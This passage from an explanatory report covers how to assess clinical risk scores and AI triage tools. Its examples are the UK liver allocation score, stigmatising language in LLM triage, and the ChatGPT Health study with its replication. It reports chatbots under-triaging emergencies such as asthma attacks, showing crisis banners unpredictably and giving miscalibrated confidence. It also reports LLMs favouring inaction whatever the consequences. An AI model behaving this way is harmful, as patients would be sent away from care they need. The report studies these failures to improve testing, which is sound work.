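The limit removes 30 years from the woman's gain and only ten from the man's, which puts him first.

The same pattern appears among real patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit. The score predicted a median survival without a transplant of 861 days for people aged 25 to 49 and 263 days for those aged 60 or over. With a transplant, the predictions were almost identical, at 1,573 and 1,599 days. The older group's median predicted benefit was nearly twice the younger group's, 1,317 days against 706, although a standard measure of liver disease severity was the same in both.

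About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the prediction of survival after a transplant hardly affects the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon people will die without a new liver. Ranking patients this way is close to treating the sickest first, which some people would defend, but the scheme's stated aim was to help those who would benefit most.

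A patient group had warned in 2015 that the five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger people. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. They had even less information about survival on the waiting list, since few patients stay on it for more than two years. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score, it filled this gap with an estimated survival curve based partly on data from other registries.

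The score also predicted that, of two otherwise identical patients, the one with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the cancer patients may have been healthier in other ways. The fault lay in the difference between the two models, so nobody could see it by reading just one of them. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to argue for more transparent algorithms.

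The scheme's monitoring committee had noticed that cancer patients were receiving few offers, and a working group formed in November 2019 to update the score. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the update took effect in October 2022. It corrected the bias against cancer patients but kept the five-year limit. In May 2023 the organisation also set the factor for whether the patient was in hospital to zero, even though it was statistically significant.

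The age problem became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She had learned of the score by accident and found that doctors could not override it and patients could not appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. These figures disprove the specialist's claim but not the broader complaint about age. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than people over 60.

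The scheme may still have saved lives overall. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it did, but suspect that the reason was the score's better measurement of need or the national sharing of livers. The ninety-month review's results are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards, the figure ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year.

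An official review followed. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked for independent checking of the calculation, a new look at age, and consideration of patients' quality of life while they wait. PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *NLOS*, its response to the review's draft report, shows that the reviewers linked these patients' long waits to the weight given to age. The reviewers recommended a simpler score based on need that doesn't use unadjusted age, along with an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support also complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect.

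Manas (2025) announced in December's *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who wrote about the cancer fault, would help lead its implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that statisticians were studying the recommendations' likely effects the month before. Removing age would probably help younger patients, but it would not by itself make the score measure years of life gained. Under a five-year limit, a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same test results would get similar scores, however much longer the younger patient could expect to live.

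### One detail that changes who goes first

Language models read notes as well as measurements, so a phrase in a patient's record can affect how they rank that patient. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested this with emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. They asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to get worse and which should have priority. Given neutral clinical information, all three picked the higher-risk patient much more often than chance.

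The researchers then added a detail and asked the models again. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that they made 221,556 comparisons using 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned a model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results, and the effect varied greatly between models, but the frequent-visitor label did some harm in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

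Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Tone may not explain all of the difference, because the paired phrases did not always describe the same facts. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient is in more immediate medical danger, which makes it harder to justify moving them down the queue.

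The study judged the models by what later happened to patients. This is a strength, because a test against nurses' ratings could have favored a model that reproduced the nurses' prejudices. But later deterioration also depends partly on treatment. If staff took frequent visitors less seriously, some of those patients may have deteriorated because they waited too long. The models also compared only two patients at a time, and no hospital was using them for this purpose.

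A stigmatising phrase can stay in a patient's record for years. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* warns that staff copy such terms from one note to the next, where other teams read them. A model that summarises old notes could therefore show the nurse on duty a remark they would otherwise never have seen.

### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal harm

A developer may report that a score is equally accurate for two groups of patients. In a hypothetical example, it is right for 90% of the patients in each group.

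| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Emergencies | 100 | 100 |
| Emergencies missed | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 80 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% |

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the errors cause 280 units of harm in group A and 820 in group B.

A score can have the same area under the curve in two groups and still have a similar problem, because the area does not measure calibration. If the score gives everyone in group B half their true risk, a patient with a true risk of 16% gets a score of 8% and falls below a 9% threshold. Comparing predicted risks with outcomes within each group would reveal this. Ashour and El-Banna call for such checks before hospitals use AI triage routinely.

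A risk score can be well calibrated in every group and still misstate the true risk if the label is wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 patients in group B have emergencies but doctors recognise only 60 of them, a score that assigns an average risk of 6% will match the records, although the true average is 10%.

When emergencies are more common in one group than another, it is generally mathematically impossible for an imperfect score to be calibrated for both groups and also have the same rates of missed emergencies and false alarms in both. The organisation, not the developer, should decide which differences to accept.

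### When the records no longer resemble the patients

An epidemic or a disaster can make a sound score wrong within days, most simply by changing how common emergencies are. Suppose 5% of breathless patients had an emergency when developers fitted the score, and 20% do during an epidemic. If emergencies still look the same, every patient's odds of an emergency are multiplied by 4.75. A patient with a predicted risk of 3% now has a risk of about 13%. A hospital that knows the new rate can correct for this with a simple calculation.

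No such calculation works for a new disease whose warning signs differ from those in the records. Treatment may change too. If intensive care fills up, the asthma patients in the earlier example could face a risk of 20% while their score stays at 5%. The people who come to hospital may also differ, because some stay away for fear of infection and others can't reach it.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models handled shifted or missing triage data better than conventional machine learning did. This is useful when staff have no time to fill in every field, but it does not show that the models would recognise a disease absent from both their training and the test.

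Sometimes it is sensible to stop relying on the score. Between 27 March and 9 July 2020, during the first wave of Covid, NHS Blood and Transplant let centres offer livers to any clinically urgent patient instead of only the one the scheme had named. An assessor should ask who could decide to stop using the score in an emergency and how staff would then choose patients. Slower changes after a system enters use require regular monitoring.

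### Checks an assessor can run

The assessor can begin by checking that the developer can say in one sentence what outcome the score predicts (its label), who recorded it, over what period, for which patients and under what treatment. For the liver score, the sentence would include "days alive during the next five years". The assessor then writes the organisation's aim underneath and looks for a patient for whom the two differ, such as a 30-year-old who could live for decades. If the label exists only for people who received a test or a bed, the developer should explain what happened to everyone else.

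An assessor can ask clinicians to read 20 records from each end of the score range, without seeing the scores, and say which patients they would worry about. The assessor can also invent patients who differ in only one respect. Changing a liver patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" would have exposed the fault in the British score before anyone used it. A surprising result is not always an error, though. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues replied to the critics that young cancer patients often have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants. The assessor needs to find out whether the disease, the treatment or the data collection explains the result.

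With a language model, the assessor can change one detail at a time in real records whose outcomes are known. The model's answers may vary even when the record stays the same, so the assessor first runs each unaltered record several times. The assessor then adds a detail to one patient's record in a pair, moves it to the other's, and counts both the changes that help the patient who later deteriorated and those that hurt that patient. Some of the details should be medically important. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* found that evidence beyond the patient's opening complaint did not improve the models' triage. If the assessor adds dangerously low blood pressure to the record of the woman at the clinic and her rating stays the same, the model has a fault that a test of stigmatising words would miss.

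Checking calibration by group requires enough patients in each group with scores near the threshold. If 200 people in one group have a score of about 10%, the assessor should expect around 20 emergencies, and anything from 12 to 28 could easily be chance. If there are 34, the score is almost certainly too low for that group. With only 30 people, the assessor should expect three emergencies, but there would be six or more about 7% of the time even if the score were perfectly calibrated. The hospital can combine several years of records or ask other hospitals for theirs. Until there are enough records, the assessor should list that group's calibration as unknown, even if the score is well calibrated for patients as a whole.

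## Testing the system's advice before anyone relies on it

A system trained on sound data can still give bad advice if its threshold is poorly set or if the wording of a question affects its answer. The assessor therefore has to test it on cases and check what it recommends. Some tests use vignettes, short written cases with an answer that experts have agreed on. Others use the records of real patients and compare the system's output with what happened to them.

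### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a ChatGPT feature that gives health advice to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI reported within weeks that about 40 million people were using it every day. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days after the launch for their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

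The researchers wrote each of 30 clinical stories in two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results and pulse. They gave the chatbot each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which covered every combination of race (Black or white), gender (man or woman), whether the patient mentioned that someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. This produced 960 conversations.

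Every prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three doctors had already set the correct levels independently, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They accepted only one level for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level.

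| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% in the last row became the headline when Mount Sinai, where most of the researchers work, announced that the tool had under-triaged more than half the cases that needed emergency care.

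### Where the 52% comes from

According to the study's supplement, the 52% is 33 of 64 answers, and those answers concern only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). One of the journal's reviewers objected to this, so the researchers tested four more emergencies with more typical symptoms.

| Emergency | Missed with test results | Missed without test results |
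|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The headline miss rate would have been 17% if the researchers had included all six conditions from the start, and 88% if they had included only asthma. None of these figures estimates how often a real user with an emergency gets bad advice, because the researchers did not choose the conditions to match the emergencies users have.

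In the published peer-review file, the same reviewer also objected that the 960 tests were not really all different, because changing the patient's race, sex or insurance hardly affected most answers. For the emergencies, the 16 variants were more like 16 repetitions of the same question.

The asthma result is still worrying. In the version with test results, the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and had low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide. Raised carbon dioxide during an attack can mean the patient is tiring and will soon be unable to breathe adequately. The chatbot mentioned this sign in its explanations, then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

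### Reassuring remarks and crisis messages

In the borderline cases, a remark playing down the symptoms made the chatbot's answers less stable. The share of answers that differed from the chatbot's original one rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a margin of error from 3.7 to 36.6, which is larger than the fourfold rise because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

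The remark did not clearly make the advice less cautious. Of the 40 answers that changed, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent. The 40 include eight where nobody had made such a remark. Only three of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest level the doctors accepted. The remark had no significant effect on under-triage in the cases with one correct answer.

Race and sex also had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence of fairness. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to seven and a half times those for white patients.

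The researchers also checked when the chatbot displayed a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. They wrote seven stories about people with suicidal thoughts, again with and without test results, and used 16 variants of each of the resulting 14 vignettes. In one story, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal blood results, although those results have no bearing on the danger. In ten of the 14 vignettes, the banner never appeared.

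The evidence shows that the chatbot's alert banner appeared unpredictably, which is a serious fault in a safeguard. The supplement only weakly supports the claim in Mount Sinai's announcement that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner appeared in 16 of 96 conversations where the person had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 where the person had active thoughts but no method, but each total comes from a single story. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote in their reply to the reviewer that they had found no systematic relationship with severity. The researchers counted only the banner, so the evidence does not show whether the chatbot's written replies also failed to suggest help.

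### The same cases in other formats

According to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, OpenAI replied that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI added that it continually updates the model.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this objection. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, in four formats, to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A second doctor checked that the versions in a patient's own words kept the same facts and urgency. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned each prose answer to one of the four levels, so each also judged its own answers.

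| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Correct on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% | 82% |
| Original | Prose | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's own words | Prose | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 21% | 84% |

The emergencies are the same four vignettes behind the 52% figure. When the models had to choose a letter, patient-style wording made little difference to overall accuracy and may have helped slightly. The models scored worst when they answered the same messages in prose.

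Many of the prose answers counted as misses did more than advise the patient to wait. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale had no level for "today" between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the judges often chose the less urgent one. Across all the vignettes, about 60% of prose answers made escalation depend on something the model did not know.

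An earlier experiment by the same team produced the opposite result. It used a different asthma case, written by a language model under a doctor's direction. GPT-5.2 correctly recommended emergency care in four of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the 25 letter runs and all 25 of the free-text runs. Two Claude models did so every time in both formats. Yet on the original study's asthma vignette without test results, the models recommended the emergency department in four of 12 runs with the original prompt and in none of 12 when they answered a patient's message in prose. The assessor therefore can't assume that either format is always safer.

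### Which claims survive

The 52% figure depends on two conditions and changes with the test format, so it does not show that a chatbot misses half of all emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that 52% was probably a lower limit, because real patients give less complete information than a vignette. But real patients can also answer questions, which the test did not allow.

The original study's evidence about one fault in the product is stronger. With the original prompt, the six general models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health had failed to do so on the same variant and on 12 of the other 15. The format was the same, so it can't explain this difference. Yamin and colleagues likewise found that the service caught fewer emergencies than the probabilities of its reported underlying model would have allowed. The product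 that patients use may therefore behave differently from the model inside it, so the assessor needs to test the product.

The asthma case without test results is harder to judge. Almost every model in every format rated it below an emergency, and the doctor who audited the replication thought this was appropriate. The three doctors who labelled the original vignettes had agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but all three were on the research team and one had compiled the guidelines they used. A hospital can ask clinicians outside the developer's team to relabel the disputed cases.

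In their replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues obtained a new answer for each format instead of rescoring the same one, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring. They titled an earlier version of the paper "Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure", but narrowed that claim in the latest version. They also accept that a single message and reply does not reflect how people use a chatbot. They most want to see a test in which the model can ask questions during a conversation and receives answers that the researchers wrote in advance.

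OpenAI was right that the test was unlike ordinary use, but this doesn't show the service performs better in ordinary use. OpenAI's point about updates also applies to good results. The perfect score on the four typical emergencies dates from 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had changed in between.

### Tests on real records

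Testing on records avoids one weakness of vignettes because the patients are real. In their October 2026 review, Ashour and El-Banna excluded studies that used only simulated cases. They pooled four studies that compared each system's risk estimates with later critical illness, and found an area under the curve of 0.874. In those studies, conventional triage scored between 0.74 and 0.80, and the AI models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

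The four studies are reasonably good evidence that software can rank patients better than the usual scales. They are little help in judging chatbots, because they date from 2018 to 2021 and tested conventional risk models on hospital data. Those records would not include people who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice.

The results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain. For a new hospital, the review's statistical model predicts an area from 0.80 to 0.92. The reviewers judged only one of the review's 14 studies of prediction models to have a low risk of bias. Six had a high risk and seven were unclear, mostly because of how the researchers analysed the data and checked their models.

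A hospital needs a threshold to act on a ranking, but most of the studies did not report sensitivity and false alarms together at thresholds the reviewers could compare, so the reviewers pooled the area under the ROC curve instead. Suppose the scores of patients with and without critical illness follow two bell curves of equal width. With an area of 0.874, a hospital that wants to catch 80% of critical illness would raise false alarms for about 22% of the other patients. To catch 95%, it would have to accept false alarms for about half of them. Real scores may follow other curves, so a hospital needs the developer's figures at the threshold it intends to use.

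### Choosing the cases

A useful test set includes both emergencies that the system must not miss and minor problems for which it should advise staying home, because a system can do well on either group alone by giving everyone the same advice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50%.

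A program that always answered "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" would be right on 38 of the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes, or 63%, but would miss every emergency. ChatGPT Health was right about 81% of the time. Any accuracy figure is easier to judge next to the best score a program could get by giving every patient the same answer.

The simple rule does well because of the borderline cases. In 24 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and a possible blood clot in the leg, the doctors accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Testers should include such cases because experts disagree about them, but should score them separately from the rest. For these cases, how often the system chose the more urgent of the two acceptable answers is more informative, because it shows which way the system leans. The hospital can then compare that with its chosen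 cost ratio.

Test emergencies also need to vary in how obvious they are. ChatGPT Health would have looked perfect if tested only on the four typical emergencies, and useless if tested only on asthma. For each dangerous condition, clinicians could write a textbook case, an early case, and one where a reassuring detail hides the danger. A test of the hospital's security software could likewise include obvious attacks, obvious false alerts, and alerts that experienced analysts would handle in different ways.

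Results for high-risk cases should be reported separately, because a model can do worse on them than its overall score suggests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on 150 respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of the 50 high-risk ones, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% of all cases and 22% of the high-risk ones. A model can also give acceptable advice on urgency but respond poorly to a crisis. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT's advice on urgency was acceptable in 80% of cases, but it gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 cases that called for one. The other two models did so in eight and four cases.

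### How many emergencies a test needs

A system can get every case right on a small test and still have a high miss rate. If it misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it catches all n independent emergencies in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. A perfect score makes miss rates above that value implausible, but it doesn't rule out lower ones.

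| Independent emergencies, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger tests, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. In a test of 300 cases, one miss raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The calculation works only if the cases are independent and resemble the emergencies the system will face. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right on the typical emergencies, but those answers covered only four conditions. A system that handles one stroke patient correctly will probably handle the same patient correctly with a different race or sex, so the answers are probably not independent. If they were, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 2.3%. For estimating the share of emergency conditions the system fails to recognise, the test has only four cases,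 and the upper limit is 53%.

Most organisations can't write vignettes of 300 different emergencies, but they can add real cases from their own records, share vignettes with other hospitals, or report a weaker conclusion. "No misses in 60 emergencies, so the miss rate could be as high as 5%" is far more informative to the people approving the system than "100% sensitivity".

### Repeating and varying the test

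If a language model misses a particular emergency in one run out of ten, a single run probably won't reveal the problem. Ten runs have a 65% chance of showing at least one miss, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. These repeated runs measure how stable the advice is for one patient and do not count towards the 300.

A system's stated confidence may not show which answers a person should check. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared once Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that almost 96% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. A hospital that plans to refer only low-confidence cases to a nurse should first check how many of the system's errors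 would reach her.

The test format should match how people will use the system. If software will read a one-letter answer and put the patient in a queue, the test can require a one-letter answer. If patients will read prose, clinicians need to judge the prose on an urgency scale that includes "today". Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that their two automated judges disagreed on 11.5% of prose answers to patients' messages. The results should include the number of disagreements and a doctor's assessment of a sample of the answers.

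These checks differ greatly in cost. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) suggests using large automated tests early to find broad accuracy problems. Closer to deployment, it suggests using simulated conversations to check whether the system asks enough questions and explains itself clearly. It found that automated grading needs checking against clinicians' judgements and should not replace their review.

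### Rewording a dilemma so that inaction changes sides

Some advice has no agreed answer to test against, but an assessor can still test whether it is consistent. Asking a chatbot both "Should I go to hospital?" and "Should I stay at home?" shows whether it tends to say no however the question is worded. To test whether it prefers doing nothing, the assessor also has to change what happens by default, because in both questions the person stays at home if nobody acts.

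The case of the suspected intruder on the hospital network has two versions. In the first, the network stays connected unless the analyst disconnects it. In the second, the software will disconnect the network in one minute unless she stops it. The question in both is whether she should intervene.

| Disconnect the network? | Stop the disconnection? | What the answers have in common |
|---|---|---|
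| Yes | No | Both favour disconnecting |
| No | Yes | Both favour staying connected |
| No | No | Both favour inaction, although the results are opposite |
| Yes | Yes | Both favour action, although the results are opposite |

Either of the first two pairs of answers may be sound advice. A system that answers "no" twice shows omission bias, a preference for inaction regardless of the consequences. Cheung and colleagues first found this bias to be stronger in language models than in people, then found it again in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The study also measured a separate tendency to say "no". According to 404 Media, the wording of the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7.

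Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong biases, while the version without this training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ, so a good test result for one may not hold for the other.

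*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-version test to eight models with 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer. The friend waits for an instruction in one version and will go ahead unless stopped in the other. The share of dilemmas in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and was lower for larger models in the same family. Counting only these "no, no" pairs would wrongly rank Gemini 2.0 Flash as the most consistent model, because it also chose action both times in 23% of dilemmas. Its preferred outcome stayed the same in only 71%, compared with 84% for Llama 3.1 70B.

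These are older models, and the dilemmas were chosen to provoke disagreement. The rate of omission bias averaged about 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random selection from the larger pool. Asking the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, though sometimes by pushing them towards action instead.

A model that prefers inaction in moral dilemmas may not prefer it in triage. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested leaned towards sending people to hospital, which is usually the more active choice. So an assessor who wants to know how a system will treat a suspected intruder has to test it on reworded cases about intruders.

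Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that in a yes-or-no question, the model's judgement, the word it uses and that word's position in the list of options all change together, so a single reworded question cannot show which of them caused the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect a model's responses. The assessor can replace "yes" and "no" with "disconnect" and "stay connected", present them in both orders, and repeat each version several times.

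Both versions must also give the same facts about the alert. If the second implies that the software has already confirmed an attack, a model that changes its preferred outcome may be reasoning correctly. The wording should therefore state that the disconnection is automatic after any alert of this kind.

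## Testing how people decide with the system's advice

In most of the settings described so far, a patient, nurse or analyst receives the system's advice and then decides. That person may leave out important facts, misread the advice, trust it too much or stop looking at it. The person and the system together can therefore do much worse than the system alone, so the assessor also needs to test them together.

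### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios and judged what was wrong with the patient and what care the patient needed. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

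| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than those without one. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that some users gave the model incomplete information or misinterpreted its first answer. The models also contributed by focusing on a single term or responding differently to similar symptoms. If the 69-year-old woman typed only that she was tired and had a cold, a model that didn't ask about her breathing would have little reason to suspect a heart problem.

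The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is really short of breath may describe it better or worse than they did. The models were also much older than those of late 2026. But the trial found that neither medical exams nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do. So the assessor of a system meant for the public should ask for a test with members of the public. The test would need about 270 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 56% to 44%.

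### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following a system's advice when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested it with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read cases of patients with failing lungs and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

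People also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors, half of them using GPT-4, worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. Reluctance to accept its advice explains only part of the gap, because the researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own.

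You can't tell from accuracy alone which of these faults an organisation has. Suppose two wards use the same system for 100 yes-or-no decisions, and its advice is right in 80 of them.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 77 | 77 |

Both wards do slightly worse than the system would alone. Encouraging staff to trust the system more might help in ward B but would be dangerous in ward A, where staff already follow three-quarters of the bad advice.

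Measuring over-reliance requires many cases in which the advice is wrong. If a system errs in 2% of cases, 500 ordinary cases will contain only about ten errors. The assessor can plant more errors in a simulation, where no patient is at risk. Staff who suspect this will probably check the advice more carefully than usual, so the result may understate over-reliance.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice led the experts to abandon a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. A time limit did not raise that rate. It appeared to make the errors larger, but this finding is tentative because there were so few participants.

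### Alarms that staff stop answering

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms after receiving too many, especially false or repeated ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues analysed how 112 American primary care clinicians responded to reminders in their electronic records. The clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same consultation. This was an observational study, so differences between patients who trigger many reminders and those who trigger few may explain some of the drop.

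Alarm fatigue can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, point A raised 119 alarms and caught 48% of emergencies, while point B raised about 238 and caught 95%. If staff act on 90% of the alarms at A but only 45% at B, they respond to about 43% of emergencies at either point. The usual threshold calculation assumes staff respond to every alarm.

An assessor can get the response rate from the system's logs. The rate is worth breaking down by hour of the shift and by how many alarms the same person has already had that day. Such a count would have shown that nobody had handled the alerts on at least 16 HSE systems the day before the Irish ransomware attack.

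### Three systems in working emergency departments

Live tests are fairly rare. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that only eight of its 20 studies evaluated a tool in live or prospective use, mostly at single hospitals.

Three studies are particularly relevant to triage. In a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*, Taylor and colleagues evaluated TriageGO, which recommends an urgency level to nurses. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, analyses the costs and gives the main results. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compares software from the Polish company Infermedica with two standard triage scales in Istanbul. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of SHAKED, an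 Israeli system that uses several language models to advise emergency doctors.

| | TriageGO | Infermedica | SHAKED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after introduction | Three triage methods in one department | One unit with the tool, one without |
| Random assignment | No | Claimed, but doubtful | None reported |
| Size | 170,723 visits to three departments | 18,000 patients in 23 days | 1,138 patients in four weeks |
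| Effect on time | Median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes | Average wait of 15 minutes, against 25 and 35 | Stay of 4.9 hours in both units |
| Funding and interests | Several researchers worked for the owner | None declared | No funder reported |

**TriageGO** estimates a patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It converts these risks into a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and shows its reasons to the nurse, who can choose a different level. After its introduction, the share of visits rated 4 or 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, which let more patients use fast-track areas. Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the software, after adjusting for other changes.

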